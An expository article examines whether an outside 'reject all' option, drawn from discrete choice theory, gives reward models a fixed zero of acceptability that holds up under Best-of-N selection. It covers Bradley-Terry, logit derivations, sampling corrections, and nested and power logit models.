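# Can an outside option give reward models a standard of acceptability that survives Best-of-N selection?

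## Why a reward model can rank responses without knowing whether any is good enough

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to a language model's response to a prompt. Developers use reward models to train language models toward responses that people prefer, and to pick the best of several candidate responses when a user makes a request. Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. A reward model can learn to rank responses from these comparisons, but they contain no information about whether anyone would accept the top-ranked response. A system that could decline to answer, or hand the request to a person, needs that information.

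One remedy comes from discrete choice theory, the study of how people pick one item from a set. It is to let the chooser reject everything on offer, and to measure every response against that outside option. It is harder to determine whether this standard stays reliable once a system draws many responses and keeps only the highest-scoring one.

### From comparisons to scores

Annotators can often compare two answers much more easily than they can write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. Their running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred the second answer, and a reward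 model trained on the pair receives only that preference. If both models had named the wrong person, an annotator required to choose would still have picked one, and the label would have had the same form.

The approach was developed at OpenAI. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts with *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues moved from summaries to general instructions and asked annotators to rank four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt supplied 6 to 36 comparisons.

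To turn comparisons into scores, both teams relied on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which analysts of sport also use to rank teams. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

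The gap between two responses' scores is the logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers the higher-scoring one. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%.

The model is probabilistic because annotators disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that the annotators who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, explain that the formula above follows exactly from three assumptions about this disagreement: every response has a fixed true value, each annotator misjudges it by some personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution.

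Training then amounts to finding scores that make the recorded choices likely. If $y_w$ is the response that the annotator preferred and $y_l$ the other one, the quantity to minimise is

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where the average runs over all comparisons in the dataset. A pair adds little to this loss when the preferred response already scores well above its rival, and a lot when the order is wrong. The function r is normally a pretrained language model whose last layer engineers have replaced with one that outputs a single number.

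Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to use a trained reward model. A system draws N responses to a prompt independently from the language model, scores each with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one, the winner. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes it as a widely used way to improve responses through extra computation, with diminishing returns as N rises. It requires no further training of the language model, and N can range from a few to hundreds.

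### The missing zero

Suppose that someone adds the same number c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt x, and chooses that number separately for each prompt. The predicted probability that $y_1$ beats $y_2$ becomes

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+c(x)] - [r(x,y_2)+c(x)]\big)$$
$$= \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

which is the probability from before the shift. Every comparison probability is unchanged, so the loss is unchanged too, and no quantity of same-prompt comparisons can favour one choice of c(x) over another.

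Suppose a reward model gives two responses scores of 3 and 2. The gap is 1, so the first response is predicted to win 73% of the time. Subtracting 4 from both scores gives −1 and −2, which leaves the gap and the prediction unchanged. Both sets of scores therefore fit any comparisons between the two responses equally well. But a developer who returns only responses with positive scores would return the higher-scoring response under the first set and withhold it under the second.

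In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ only by a function of the prompt, however large. They call such reward functions equivalent and describe this under-specification as well known. The result also holds for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of more than two responses, so longer rankings like those Ouyang and colleagues collected don't determine the function of the prompt either. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues also show that equivalent reward functions lead to the same optimal language model when developers train it to earn a high reward while staying close to its starting point, which helps explain why practitioners can tolerate the under-specification. It doesn't affect Best-of-N selection either, since adding c(x) to all N scores leaves the same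 response on top.

A trained reward model gives some responses positive scores, but where zero falls depends either on details of the network and its training that have nothing to do with quality, or on a convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Ouyang and colleagues did the same with responses written by their annotators, explaining that the loss does not change when all rewards shift by the same amount. This convention fixes only one average over the whole dataset. Scores can still be too high on one prompt and too low on another, so a positive score does not show that a response beats the human-written one for its own prompt, let alone that a user would accept it.

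Developers commonly check a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons held out from training, but a reward model could have the best attainable accuracy on that test even with an arbitrary c(x) added to its scores on every prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility and describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device".

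For the same reason, Jacobson and colleagues don't compare raw scores across prompts. They replace each score with its percentile among the responses the language model would give to that prompt. This puts all prompts on a common scale from 0 to 1, which suits their aim of deciding when further sampling is worthwhile. But a percentile is still a relative measure. If the language model gives only bad responses to a prompt, the best of them will still have a percentile close to 1.

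### Why selection makes the gap matter

Best-of-N always returns a response, even when all N are unacceptable. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, call this selecting the "least bad" option and give the example of a customer service chatbot that sends a policy-compliant but useless reply when it should have passed the customer to a human agent. The chatbot can't determine from a ranking, however accurate, whether its top response is good.

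A related use of the Bradley-Terry model shows that a method can rank well without measuring absolute quality. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) ranked language models by having another model compare their answers in pairs, without access to the correct answers. On four of five benchmarks, the resulting ranking had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the ranking by true accuracy. The method worked fairly well even on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions on which the judge's own accuracy was 4.9%. It put 20% of the pairs of models in the wrong order, against 38% when the same judge marked each answer as right or wrong on its own. Yet nearly 60% of all the comparisons were between two correct answers or two incorrect ones, and the judge still picked one. Remeli and Hardt list as a limitation that the method "does not detect collective incompetence". They ranked whole models,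 but the limitation also applies to ranking single responses, because it comes from the formula that both uses share.

A reward model's inability to tell whether any response is good enough may not be a defect. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to preserve the correct order. If the learned score is a strictly increasing function of the true score, the response that maximises one also maximises the other, so a developer who wants the best available response loses nothing. On this view, Bradley-Terry probabilities are unnecessary too. Sun and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers to predict whether a response would win its comparison and used the classifier's output as the score. They tested both approaches in more than 12,000 runs across six base models and two datasets, using existing reward models in place of human annotators. Under Best-of-N with N = 500, the classifiers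 generally did better, but the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

The argument is sound for choosing among responses when the system is going to return one of them. Sun and colleagues measured success by how much the winner's score improved on the base model's, and that score can improve even when a user would reject every response. Deciding whether to answer at all is a different problem. Suppose that zero marks the border of acceptability on a true scale. Adding 5 to every score preserves the order but raises a clearly unacceptable response from −3 to 2. Replacing every score r with $e^r$ also preserves the order but makes all scores positive. Both versions satisfy the ordering condition and would pick the same winner from any set of samples, but a cutoff at zero would accept unacceptable responses with either.

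Their proposal does narrow the gap, because its ordering condition also covers responses to different prompts. In their experiments, reward models trained on comparisons across prompts did better than those trained on same-prompt pairs. A shift that varies from prompt to prompt would change the predicted result of a cross-prompt comparison, so enough of these comparisons would reduce the unknown c(x) to a single constant shared by all prompts. That constant remains unknown because none of the comparisons included "no response" as an option. Using a single cutoff for all prompts would also require annotators to set the threshold for acceptability at the same score for a limerick as for instructions on a drug dose.

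### Measuring a cutoff

Any scheme for withholding bad responses needs a threshold. A response passes if its estimated score is above that threshold. It is acceptable if an annotator who saw only that response would be more likely to take it than reject it. Some responses meet only one of these conditions. The central error is false acceptance, in which the winner of Best-of-N selection passes but is unacceptable. The invented counts below describe 1,000 prompts, with one winner for each.

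| | Winner passes | Winner does not pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner acceptable | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Winner unacceptable | 90 | 210 | 300 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

Here, 90 of the 300 unacceptable winners pass. These are false acceptances, and they make the false positive rate 30%. Of the 720 winners that pass, 630 are acceptable, so precision is 87.5%. The system returns a passing response for 720 of the 1,000 prompts, so coverage is 72%. Plain Best-of-N without a threshold would have 100% coverage, but it would return all 300 unacceptable winners, so only 70% of its responses would be acceptable.

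These measures can move in opposite directions as N grows. Suppose that a larger N produces acceptable winners on 900 of the prompts, of which 810 pass, and that 60 of the other 100 winners also pass. The false positive rate has doubled to 60%, but precision has risen to 93% and the number of false acceptances has fallen from 90 to 60. Someone who watched only the false positive rate would conclude that the threshold was failing, even though a user who received the responses would notice an improvement. In an experiment with film reviews, Rho and Lee saw the number of false acceptances rise from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32, but we can't tell from this count alone whether precision fell, because the number of acceptable winners that pass can rise too.

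A person who receives a passing response needs to know how far to trust it. An outside option therefore supplies a standard of acceptability that survives Best-of-N selection if the reliability of a passing response, meaning the probability that it is acceptable, does not fall as N grows. Coverage should be reported alongside reliability, because a threshold that almost no response clears can be very reliable but useless. Reliability must also not fall on hard prompts, those for which the language model rarely produces an acceptable response. Hard prompts may be a small share of traffic, so average reliability across all prompts could stay level or improve while reliability on hard prompts steadily fell.

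## The outside-option logit and the zero it defines

An annotator who may reject every response on the menu supplies the information that forced comparisons lack. Turning those rejections into scores requires a model of how people choose, and discrete choice theory usually starts from random utility. Each option i has a utility

$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $V_i$ is a fixed value and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise, and the chooser takes the option with the highest utility. The noise stands for everything that affects a choice but that the analyst can't observe, such as an annotator's taste or a detail they overlooked. Two annotators can therefore choose differently from the same menu, and so can one annotator on different days. The economist Daniel McFadden, in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972), set out the version that most later work builds on,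 and he won a Nobel Prize in 2000 for his contributions to the field.

### From noise to choice probabilities

The choice probabilities depend on how the noise is distributed. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, a lecture note, lists the usual assumptions: the noise is independent across options and people, and it always follows the same extreme value distribution. This distribution is also known as the Gumbel distribution. In its standard form, the probability that the noise falls below a value z is

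$$\Pr(\varepsilon \le z) = e^{-e^{-z}}.$$

Its density resembles a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Economists favour it largely because it leads to a simple formula. Suppose that option i turns out to have utility u. The chooser takes it if every other option j has a utility below u, which means that $\varepsilon_j$ must be below $u - V_j$. Because the noise is independent, these probabilities multiply. Summing over all possible values of u gives

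$$P(i) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(u-V_i)}\, e^{-e^{-(u-V_i)}} \prod_{j \ne i} e^{-e^{-(u-V_j)}}\, du.$$

The double exponentials combine into one. With $S = \sum_j e^{V_j}$, where the sum includes option i, the integral becomes

$$P(i) = e^{V_i} \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-u}\, e^{-S e^{-u}}\, du.$$

Substituting $t = e^{-u}$ turns the remaining integral into $\int_0^\infty e^{-St}\,dt$, which equals 1/S. The result is the multinomial logit:

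$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}.$$

With only two options, the logit is the Bradley-Terry formula. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reaches the same result differently, using the fact that the difference between two independent Gumbel variables follows a logistic distribution. Like Bradley-Terry, the logit by itself does not define a zero.

### Adding rejection to the menu

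Rho and Lee give each menu one more option, numbered 0, which stands for rejecting all the responses. Its fixed value is C(x), the level that a response to prompt x has to match before an annotator is as likely to take it as to reject it. Only differences between utilities affect choices, so C(x) can be subtracted from every value on the menu. This gives each response a normalized reward, $R_i = V_i - C(x)$, and puts the outside option at exactly zero. For a menu of J responses, the probabilities become

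$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R_j}}, \qquad P(\text{reject}) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R_j}}.$$

The 1 in each denominator is the outside option's term, $e^0$. It stays fixed when the responses' scores change, so adding a constant to those scores now changes the predictions. For the two responses discussed earlier, scores of 3 and 2 worked as well as −1 and −2, but if the scores are normalized rewards, the two sets imply very different behaviour.

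| Normalized rewards | Annotator takes the first | Annotator takes the second | Annotator rejects both | First response's share of acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% | 73.1% |
| −1 and −2 | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% | 73.1% |

A dataset of forced comparisons contains only the information in the last column, which is the same in both rows. Once annotators can reject both responses, a developer can tell the two cases apart by counting rejections.

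### How rejections fix the zero

Training follows the same principle as before: find the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. If the annotator chose option d, where d = 0 means rejection, the loss for that record is

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R_j}\Big) - R_d, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

When an annotator rejects both responses in the example, the loss is 3.35 if the model scored them 3 and 2, but only 0.41 if it scored them −1 and −2. When the annotator chooses the first response, the losses are 0.35 and 1.41 respectively. Each record therefore provides some evidence about the level of the scores as well as the gap between them.

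The effect of shifting all the scores at once shows where training will settle. If every response's score rises by a small amount c, the average loss changes by approximately

$$c \times (\text{predicted share of acceptances} - \text{observed share of acceptances}).$$

If annotators accept more often than the model predicts, raising all the scores reduces the loss, and if they accept less often, lowering the scores does. The overall level of the scores settles when the predicted and observed acceptance rates match.

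Dividing P(i) by P(reject) cancels the denominators and leaves $e^{R_i}$, so

$$R_i = \log P(i) - \log P(\text{reject}).$$

The normalized reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that an annotator chooses response i and the probability that the annotator chooses rejection. A developer could in principle estimate both probabilities by showing the same menu to many annotators and counting their choices. The zero is therefore statistically identified, meaning that with unlimited data only one position for it would fit the choices. A developer who pays for only one annotation per menu, however, has to rely on the network to infer each prompt's rejection level from similar prompts. The network's estimates can match the overall share of acceptances and still be too high for some prompts and too low for others.

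Economists use Rho and Lee's expression to study demand, with market shares in place of choice probabilities. Berry (1994), in *Estimating Discrete-Choice Models of Product Differentiation*, proposed "inverting" the formula for market shares to recover the average utility of each product from its sales. *Demand estimation without knowledge of outside good shares* (Bugni, Horowitz and Zhang, 2026) gives the inversion for the plain logit as $\ln(s_j/s_0)$, where $s_j$ is the share of potential customers who buy product j and $s_0$ is the share who buy nothing. A model without the no-purchase option would imply that raising the price of every product never reduces total sales.

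When a demand study has no record of the people who bought nothing, its estimates can depend on a guess about how many there were. Suppose 200 people buy one product, 50 buy another, and an economist assumes 1,000 potential customers. The estimated utilities are ln(0.2/0.75) = −1.32 and ln(0.05/0.75) = −2.71. If the economist assumes 2,000 potential customers, the estimates fall to −2.17 and −3.56. The gap between the products is 1.39 either way, but their distances from zero change with the assumed market size. Bugni and colleagues prove that data without the outside share generally narrow the model's parameters only to a range of values. They also cite a survey of 29 papers in leading journals, 24 of which relied on ad hoc assumptions about the size of the market or the outside option. A developer who runs an annotation project doesn't have to guess, since the project's records contain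 every menu and every rejection.

### What a score of zero means

An annotator shown only a response with a normalized reward of zero would accept it half the time. When other responses are available, the odds between this response and rejection are still even, but the others attract some of the choices. If there is one other response, with a reward of 3, annotators choose the response at zero only 4.5% of the time and reject both responses another 4.5% of the time. A response that annotators rarely choose can therefore still be at the border of acceptability.

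An even chance is a low standard for many uses. For an annotator shown a single response, the probability of acceptance is σ(R), so a developer who wants acceptance with probability p needs

$$R \ge \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

An acceptance rate of 80% requires a reward of 1.39, 90% requires 2.20, 95% requires 2.94 and 99% requires 4.60. The responses that score 3 and 2 are both acceptable, but only the first meets a 95% standard. In some settings no response can meet that standard. In Rho and Lee's simulation, annotators based their choices on true rewards between −1 and 1, so even a perfect response shown alone would have had only a 73% chance of acceptance.

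These probabilities describe annotators' choices, and annotators can accept a response with an error they didn't notice. They also describe an annotator drawn at random from the group, so a reward of zero could mean that every annotator is undecided about the response, or that half would always accept it and half never would. A single score can't distinguish these cases, though a developer might want to treat a divisive response differently from a mediocre one.

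### The noise scale and the rejection level

The outside option sets the zero, but the unit of measurement is still an assumption. Multiplying all the fixed values and all the noise by ten would leave every choice unchanged, so we can't infer the absolute size of the noise from the data. Bierlaire notes that the logit therefore assumes one scale for all options and people, and sets it to 1. A normalized reward is measured in units of this noise, so the same difference in quality produces a larger difference in reward when careful annotators judge it than when careless ones do.

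A threshold of zero is less sensitive to the noise scale than a higher one. If a developer trains on annotators and serves users whose judgments are twice as noisy, a response that scores zero still has an even chance of being judged acceptable. The chance for a response that scores 2.94 falls from 95% with the annotators to 81% with the users.

A further problem arises if the noise depends on which options the annotator is comparing. The reward model assigns each response one number, which can't change with the other options. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models, provides evidence of such an effect. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million of its votes and fitted one Bradley-Terry score to each model. Votes between versions of the same model were more one-sided than these scores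 predicted, as if the gap between the scores were 37% larger. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. A smaller release of votes from 2025 showed the same pattern, though less conclusively. One explanation is that closely related models share most of their idiosyncrasies, so much of the noise cancels when a voter compares them.

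Bakshi and colleagues treat the extension to reward models as a hypothesis, because Arena scores whole models across many prompts while a reward model scores one response to one prompt. If it holds, two samples from the same language model would share noise with each other but not with the option to reject. Annotators would then separate the two responses more sharply than they separate either one from rejection, and a model with one noise scale would misestimate the gap between the responses relative to the gap between a response and rejection.

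Rho and Lee let the rejection level $C(x)$ vary by prompt because annotators' standards depend on the task. They don't estimate it separately, and couldn't from the choices alone, because only the difference $V_i - C(x)$ affects the probabilities. A low normalized reward can therefore reflect a poor response or a prompt with a high rejection level. Rho and Lee also assume that rejection has the same value whichever responses are offered. In *Decision Conflict, Choice Deferral and Power Logit*, Gerasimou (2026) calls this a fixed "acceptability threshold" and contrasts it with models in which people also opt out because the choice is difficult.

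Annotators' standards can also change over time. Arena gives voters an outside option by letting them mark both answers as bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all between models whose versions stayed fixed. Voters called both answers bad in 17.1% of votes on average, but for the same pair of models this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among votes from the same network address, a proxy for the same person, so a change in who was voting doesn't explain the rise. The trend remained after controlling for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts.

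In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The gaps between the answers barely changed, but their distance from the outside option did. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share of rejections rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In a logit with identical prompts, that rise corresponds to lowering every normalized reward by about 0.5. An unchanged response that scored 0.3 in 2023 would have scored about −0.2 in 2024.

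Chen and colleagues can't say whether voters raised their threshold or examined the answers more closely, but either would move the zero. They found that the drift was largely shared across models. When they estimated each month's change from other models' votes and removed it, the average upward trend for a model fell from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A developer could preserve the old standard in a similar way, by asking annotators to judge a fixed set of old responses alongside each new batch and then shifting the scores so that the old responses keep the same rewards. A developer who wants to satisfy today's users would instead keep the new zero and discard or adjust the old labels.

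### When the training data contain too many rejections

The position of the zero also depends on how the developer selects the training records. Suppose annotators reject 10% of menus. Engineers often balance a dataset when one outcome is rare, so the developer might discard acceptances until half of the remaining records are rejections. The model would then train on data in which annotators reject menus five times as often as they really do.

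Let Q be an outcome's share of real choices and H its share of the training set. Selecting records by their outcome multiplies the odds of response i against rejection by a fixed factor, so the model learns

$$R'_i = R_i + \log\frac{H(i)}{Q(i)} - \log\frac{H(0)}{Q(0)}.$$

The developer's sample contains acceptances at 0.5/0.9 of their true share and rejections at 0.5/0.1 of theirs, which shifts rewards by log(0.556) − log(5) = −2.2. A response with a true reward of 2, which 88% of annotators would accept if they saw it alone, now scores −0.2 and fails a threshold of zero. The developer has unintentionally raised the standard to 90% acceptance.

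The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If annotators reject 90% of menus and the developer discards rejections until the set is balanced, every score rises by 2.2. A response that only 12% of annotators would accept then scores 0.2 and passes.

Rho and Lee warn of this bias and conclude that developers should never rebalance the data. They cite Manski and Lerman (1977), *The Estimation of Choice Probabilities from Choice Based Samples*, for the result, and write that rebalancing corrupts both the scale and the offset of the reward. Their formula supports only the claim about the offset, because it adds the same number to every response's score, which moves the zero but doesn't change the gaps between scores. Bierlaire, Bolduc and McFadden (2006), in *The estimation of Generalized Extreme Value models from choice-based samples*, describe it as a well-known property of the multinomial logit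 that ignoring how the sample was selected biases only the model's constants. The property requires a constant that is free to absorb the bias. If a reward model's network can't add a constant to all its scores, training may distort the gaps to compensate.

Sampling people according to their choices can save a lot of money, because people who make the same choice are often found in the same place. Interviewing students at a college is cheaper than finding enough of them in a random sample of households. Manski and Lerman said they aimed to confirm that such samples can reveal the underlying choice model and to "develop a suitable estimator" for them. Their method weights each record by Q/H, as *Choice-based sampling and WESML weights* explains in the documentation for the software package choicer. In the example, each rejection gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each acceptance a weight of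 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted data again contain 10% rejections, and training on them recovers the original zero. Cosslett (1981), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Choice-Based Samples*, later showed that another estimator for such samples meets a common criterion of statistical efficiency.

The other remedy is to train on the balanced data without weights and then add 2.2 to every score. This is simpler, but it relies more on the logit being the right model. Bierlaire and colleagues tested a nested logit, in which options in the same group share noise. They simulated travellers choosing between a regular train, a high-speed train and a car, and drew samples in which 60% of people took the regular train, compared with 13.4% in the population. The regular train and the car were in the same group but were sampled at different rates. When the researchers ignored the sampling, most estimates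 differed significantly from their true values, including some that weren't constants.

Their example doesn't rule out the simple correction for reward models, even if responses share noise. Suppose all the responses form one group, rejection stands alone, and the developer discards acceptances without regard to which response won. By the nested logit's formula, the bias is again a single constant, −2.2. The correction would fail if the sampling rate differed between responses in the group, for instance because the developer kept more of the records in which the longer response won.

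Both remedies require the true share of rejections. If the developer believes it is 10% when it is really 20%, they will add 2.2 instead of the correct 1.39, leaving every score about 0.8 too high. The share must also come from the prompts and language model that the developer will apply the threshold to. This gives some support to Rho and Lee's other argument, that the share of rejections is a useful signal of how good the language model is, but a developer can keep that signal by recording the share before rebalancing.

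Rho and Lee's advice is a sensible default for an ordinary annotation project. Nobody knows which menus an annotator will reject until the work is done, so discarding acceptances afterwards saves some computation but wastes labels the developer has already paid for. A developer who wants more rejections can instead collect more annotations on prompts that look difficult. Bierlaire and colleagues distinguish this kind of sampling, which depends only on characteristics known before the choice, from sampling on the choice itself. Selecting prompts this way needs no correction because it doesn't change the probability of rejection for any given prompt.

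Avoiding rebalancing is not enough for data from a working product, because the data may already be unbalanced when it reaches the developer. For example, a company might keep every conversation in which a user rejected the response but only one in twenty of the rest. A model trained on those records without a correction would score every response about 3.0 too low. Because the company knows its own storage rule, the developer can restore the zero by giving each accepted response a weight of 20.

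## What it means when an annotator rejects every response

Restoring the true share of rejections puts the zero in the right place only if annotators reject a menu because nothing on it is good enough. Chen and colleagues express this idea as a rule for Arena's voters. A voter perceives the two answers as having quality $q_a$ and $q_b$, has an acceptance threshold r, and marks both answers as bad when

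$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r.$$

If even the better answer falls below the threshold, the other one must too, so a single vote counts against both.

Annotators sometimes reject good responses. They may misjudge a response, decline because two good responses are hard to compare, or apply a much stricter threshold than other annotators do. They may also accept a bad response because a long menu gives them more chances to find something they like.

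Misjudgment alone makes a single rejection fairly weak evidence that every response is unacceptable. Suppose two responses both have a normalized reward of 1, so 73% of annotators would accept either one if they saw it alone. Under the logit, annotators would reject the pair 16% of the time. If both rewards were −2, they would reject the pair 79% of the time. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, about one in six rejected menus would contain two acceptable responses. These errors are manageable because the logit allows for them and training uses many menus. The other problems change what the zero measures, so more data won't fix them.

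### More responses give annotators more chances to accept

Under the logit, annotators reject long menus less often than short ones. Every response has its own independent noise, so each one is another chance for the annotator to see something acceptable. If J responses all have a reward of −2, the probability that an annotator accepts one of them is

$$\frac{J e^{-2}}{1 + J e^{-2}}.$$

Under the formula, the chance that an annotator accepts at least one response is 12% with one response, 21% with two, 52% with eight and 81% with 32, even though each response is clearly unacceptable on its own. This can be realistic if the responses differ. Eight unpopular jokes on different subjects might include one that suits a particular annotator. But the formula also gives 52% for eight nearly identical responses, even though an annotator who dislikes one will probably dislike the rest.

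Choice theorists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. We would expect half the commuters to keep driving and the rest to split between the two buses. The logit instead predicts that a third will drive and a third will take each bus. According to Bakshi and colleagues, the example retells one that the economist Gérard Debreu gave in 1960, which used two recordings of the same piece of music.

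The prediction follows from the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available. In the logit, the odds of driving against taking the red bus depend only on the values of those two options. The odds were even before the blue bus arrived and must stay even afterwards, so the blue bus must attract as many drivers as red-bus passengers. Rejecting every response corresponds to driving, and near-identical responses correspond to the buses. Independence also allows a developer to estimate a reward from pairs and apply it to a response that a user sees alone. If independence fails, a score of zero estimated from pairs may not mean that a single response has an even chance of acceptance.

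Economists face the same problem when they estimate demand. If 20% of shoppers buy a cereal and the manufacturer starts selling it in a second, equally appealing box, a plain logit predicts that 33% of shoppers will buy one of the two. The extra customers would all be people who previously bought nothing.

The usual remedy is the nested logit, with all the responses in one group, or nest, and rejection on its own. The nesting parameter λ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means that the responses share more of their noise. The probability that an annotator accepts some response is

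$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{A}{1+A}, \qquad A = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R_j/\lambda}\Big)^{\lambda},$$

and an annotator who accepts something picks response i with probability $e^{R_i/\lambda} / \sum_j e^{R_j/\lambda}$.

With λ = 1, this is the plain logit. As λ approaches 0, only the best response on the menu affects the probability of rejection. For J responses with the same reward R, the formula for A simplifies to $J^{\lambda} e^{R}$. With λ = 0.2, 32 copies therefore count as $32^{0.2} = 2$ independent responses. The table gives the probability that an annotator accepts one of them when every response has a reward of −2.

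| Responses on the menu | Plain logit (λ = 1) | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 21% | 19% | 13% |
| 8 | 52% | 42% | 17% |
| 32 | 81% | 68% | 21% |

λ doesn't affect the probability that an annotator accepts a response shown alone, so the nested logit preserves the meaning of a normalized reward. A developer could estimate λ by showing some annotators one response and others several similar ones. If the acceptance rate rose from 12% with one response to 17% with eight similar ones, λ would be about 0.2.

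Bakshi and colleagues provide some evidence on λ for language models' answers. They had four language models judge answers to 200 prompts from Arena, choosing the best of two or three each time. Some three-answer menus contained two answers from closely related models, such as two versions of Llama, and one from an outsider. In comparison menus, an unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the related models. Under independence, this swap would leave the odds between the other two answers unchanged. But the related answers took votes mainly from each other, which raised the outsider's odds against its remaining rival by about 10%. The effect they found in Arena's human votes would correspond to a λ between 0.8 and 0.9.

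When the researchers compared choices within each prompt, the effect fell to about 3%, which was not clearly different from zero. Related models tend to do well and badly on the same prompts, which may explain part of the larger figure. The evidence from people is also mixed. In PRISM, where 1,396 participants rated two to four answers on one screen, ratings of related answers were more strongly correlated than ratings of unrelated ones. But when Bakshi and colleagues analyzed which answers participants chose, the red-bus effect was clear for only one pair of models. In Stiennon and colleagues' dataset of Reddit summary comparisons, λ was about 0.85 for pairs from the same model, although the effect was not clear in the training portion alone.

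The judges in the menu experiment could not reject every answer, so the experiment shows whether similar answers compete mainly with each other, but not how often people reject a whole group of them. The related answers also came from different models and could differ a good deal, but 32 samples of a one-word answer may be identical, in which case λ should be close to 0. A single λ for all prompts would therefore be too low for some and too high for others.

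The problem is smaller in ordinary annotation, where people usually compare only two responses. If annotators follow a nested logit but the developer fits a plain one, the rewards of J equally good responses come out too low by (1 − λ) log J. For pairs, the error is 0.14 when λ is 0.8 and at most 0.69, which it reaches for exact copies. For menus of eight exact copies, it is 2.1. These low scores make a threshold of zero stricter than the developer intended, so they don't cause false acceptances. But the error is largest on prompts where the language model keeps giving the same answer, so adding one constant to every score can't remove it.

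### Rejecting because the choice is hard

People sometimes decline to choose even when they would be happy with any of the options. Gerasimou cites a 1995 study by Redelmeier and Shafir, in which some doctors were willing to prescribe the only available drug for a condition but prescribed nothing when there were two, because they found it hard to decide between them. Gerasimou also cites a 2015 review by Chernev and colleagues, who reported that shoppers are more likely to buy something if one product is clearly better than the others. An annotator torn between two good responses could similarly reject both.

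Gerasimou's own model of this behaviour, the power logit, gives each option a positive value $u_i$, takes its share of the total and raises that share to a power:

$$P(i) = \left(\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\right)^{p}, \qquad p > 1.$$

Because p is greater than 1, the probabilities of choosing each option on a menu of two or more add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability of choosing nothing. With p = 2, the formula describes someone who evaluates the menu twice and chooses an option only if it ranks first both times. This person always accepts the option when there is only one, but declines half the time when there are two equally good options and three quarters of the time when there are four.

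One of Gerasimou's examples, again with p = 2, starts with two options worth 10 and 0.1. The better one is obvious, so people decline only 2% of the time. Adding a third option worth 9.9 makes the top two nearly equal and raises the rate to 51%. Adding a fourth worth 100 makes the best option clear again and lowers the rate to 29%. The logit can't reproduce the rise from 2% to 51%, because under the logit, adding a response always makes rejection less likely.

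A developer can't learn a zero from rejections that follow the power logit, just as they couldn't from forced comparisons. Multiplying every value in the power logit by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged, including the probability of choosing nothing. A logit score corresponds to the logarithm of such a value, so this multiplication is equivalent to adding a constant to every score, and the rejections can't determine that constant.

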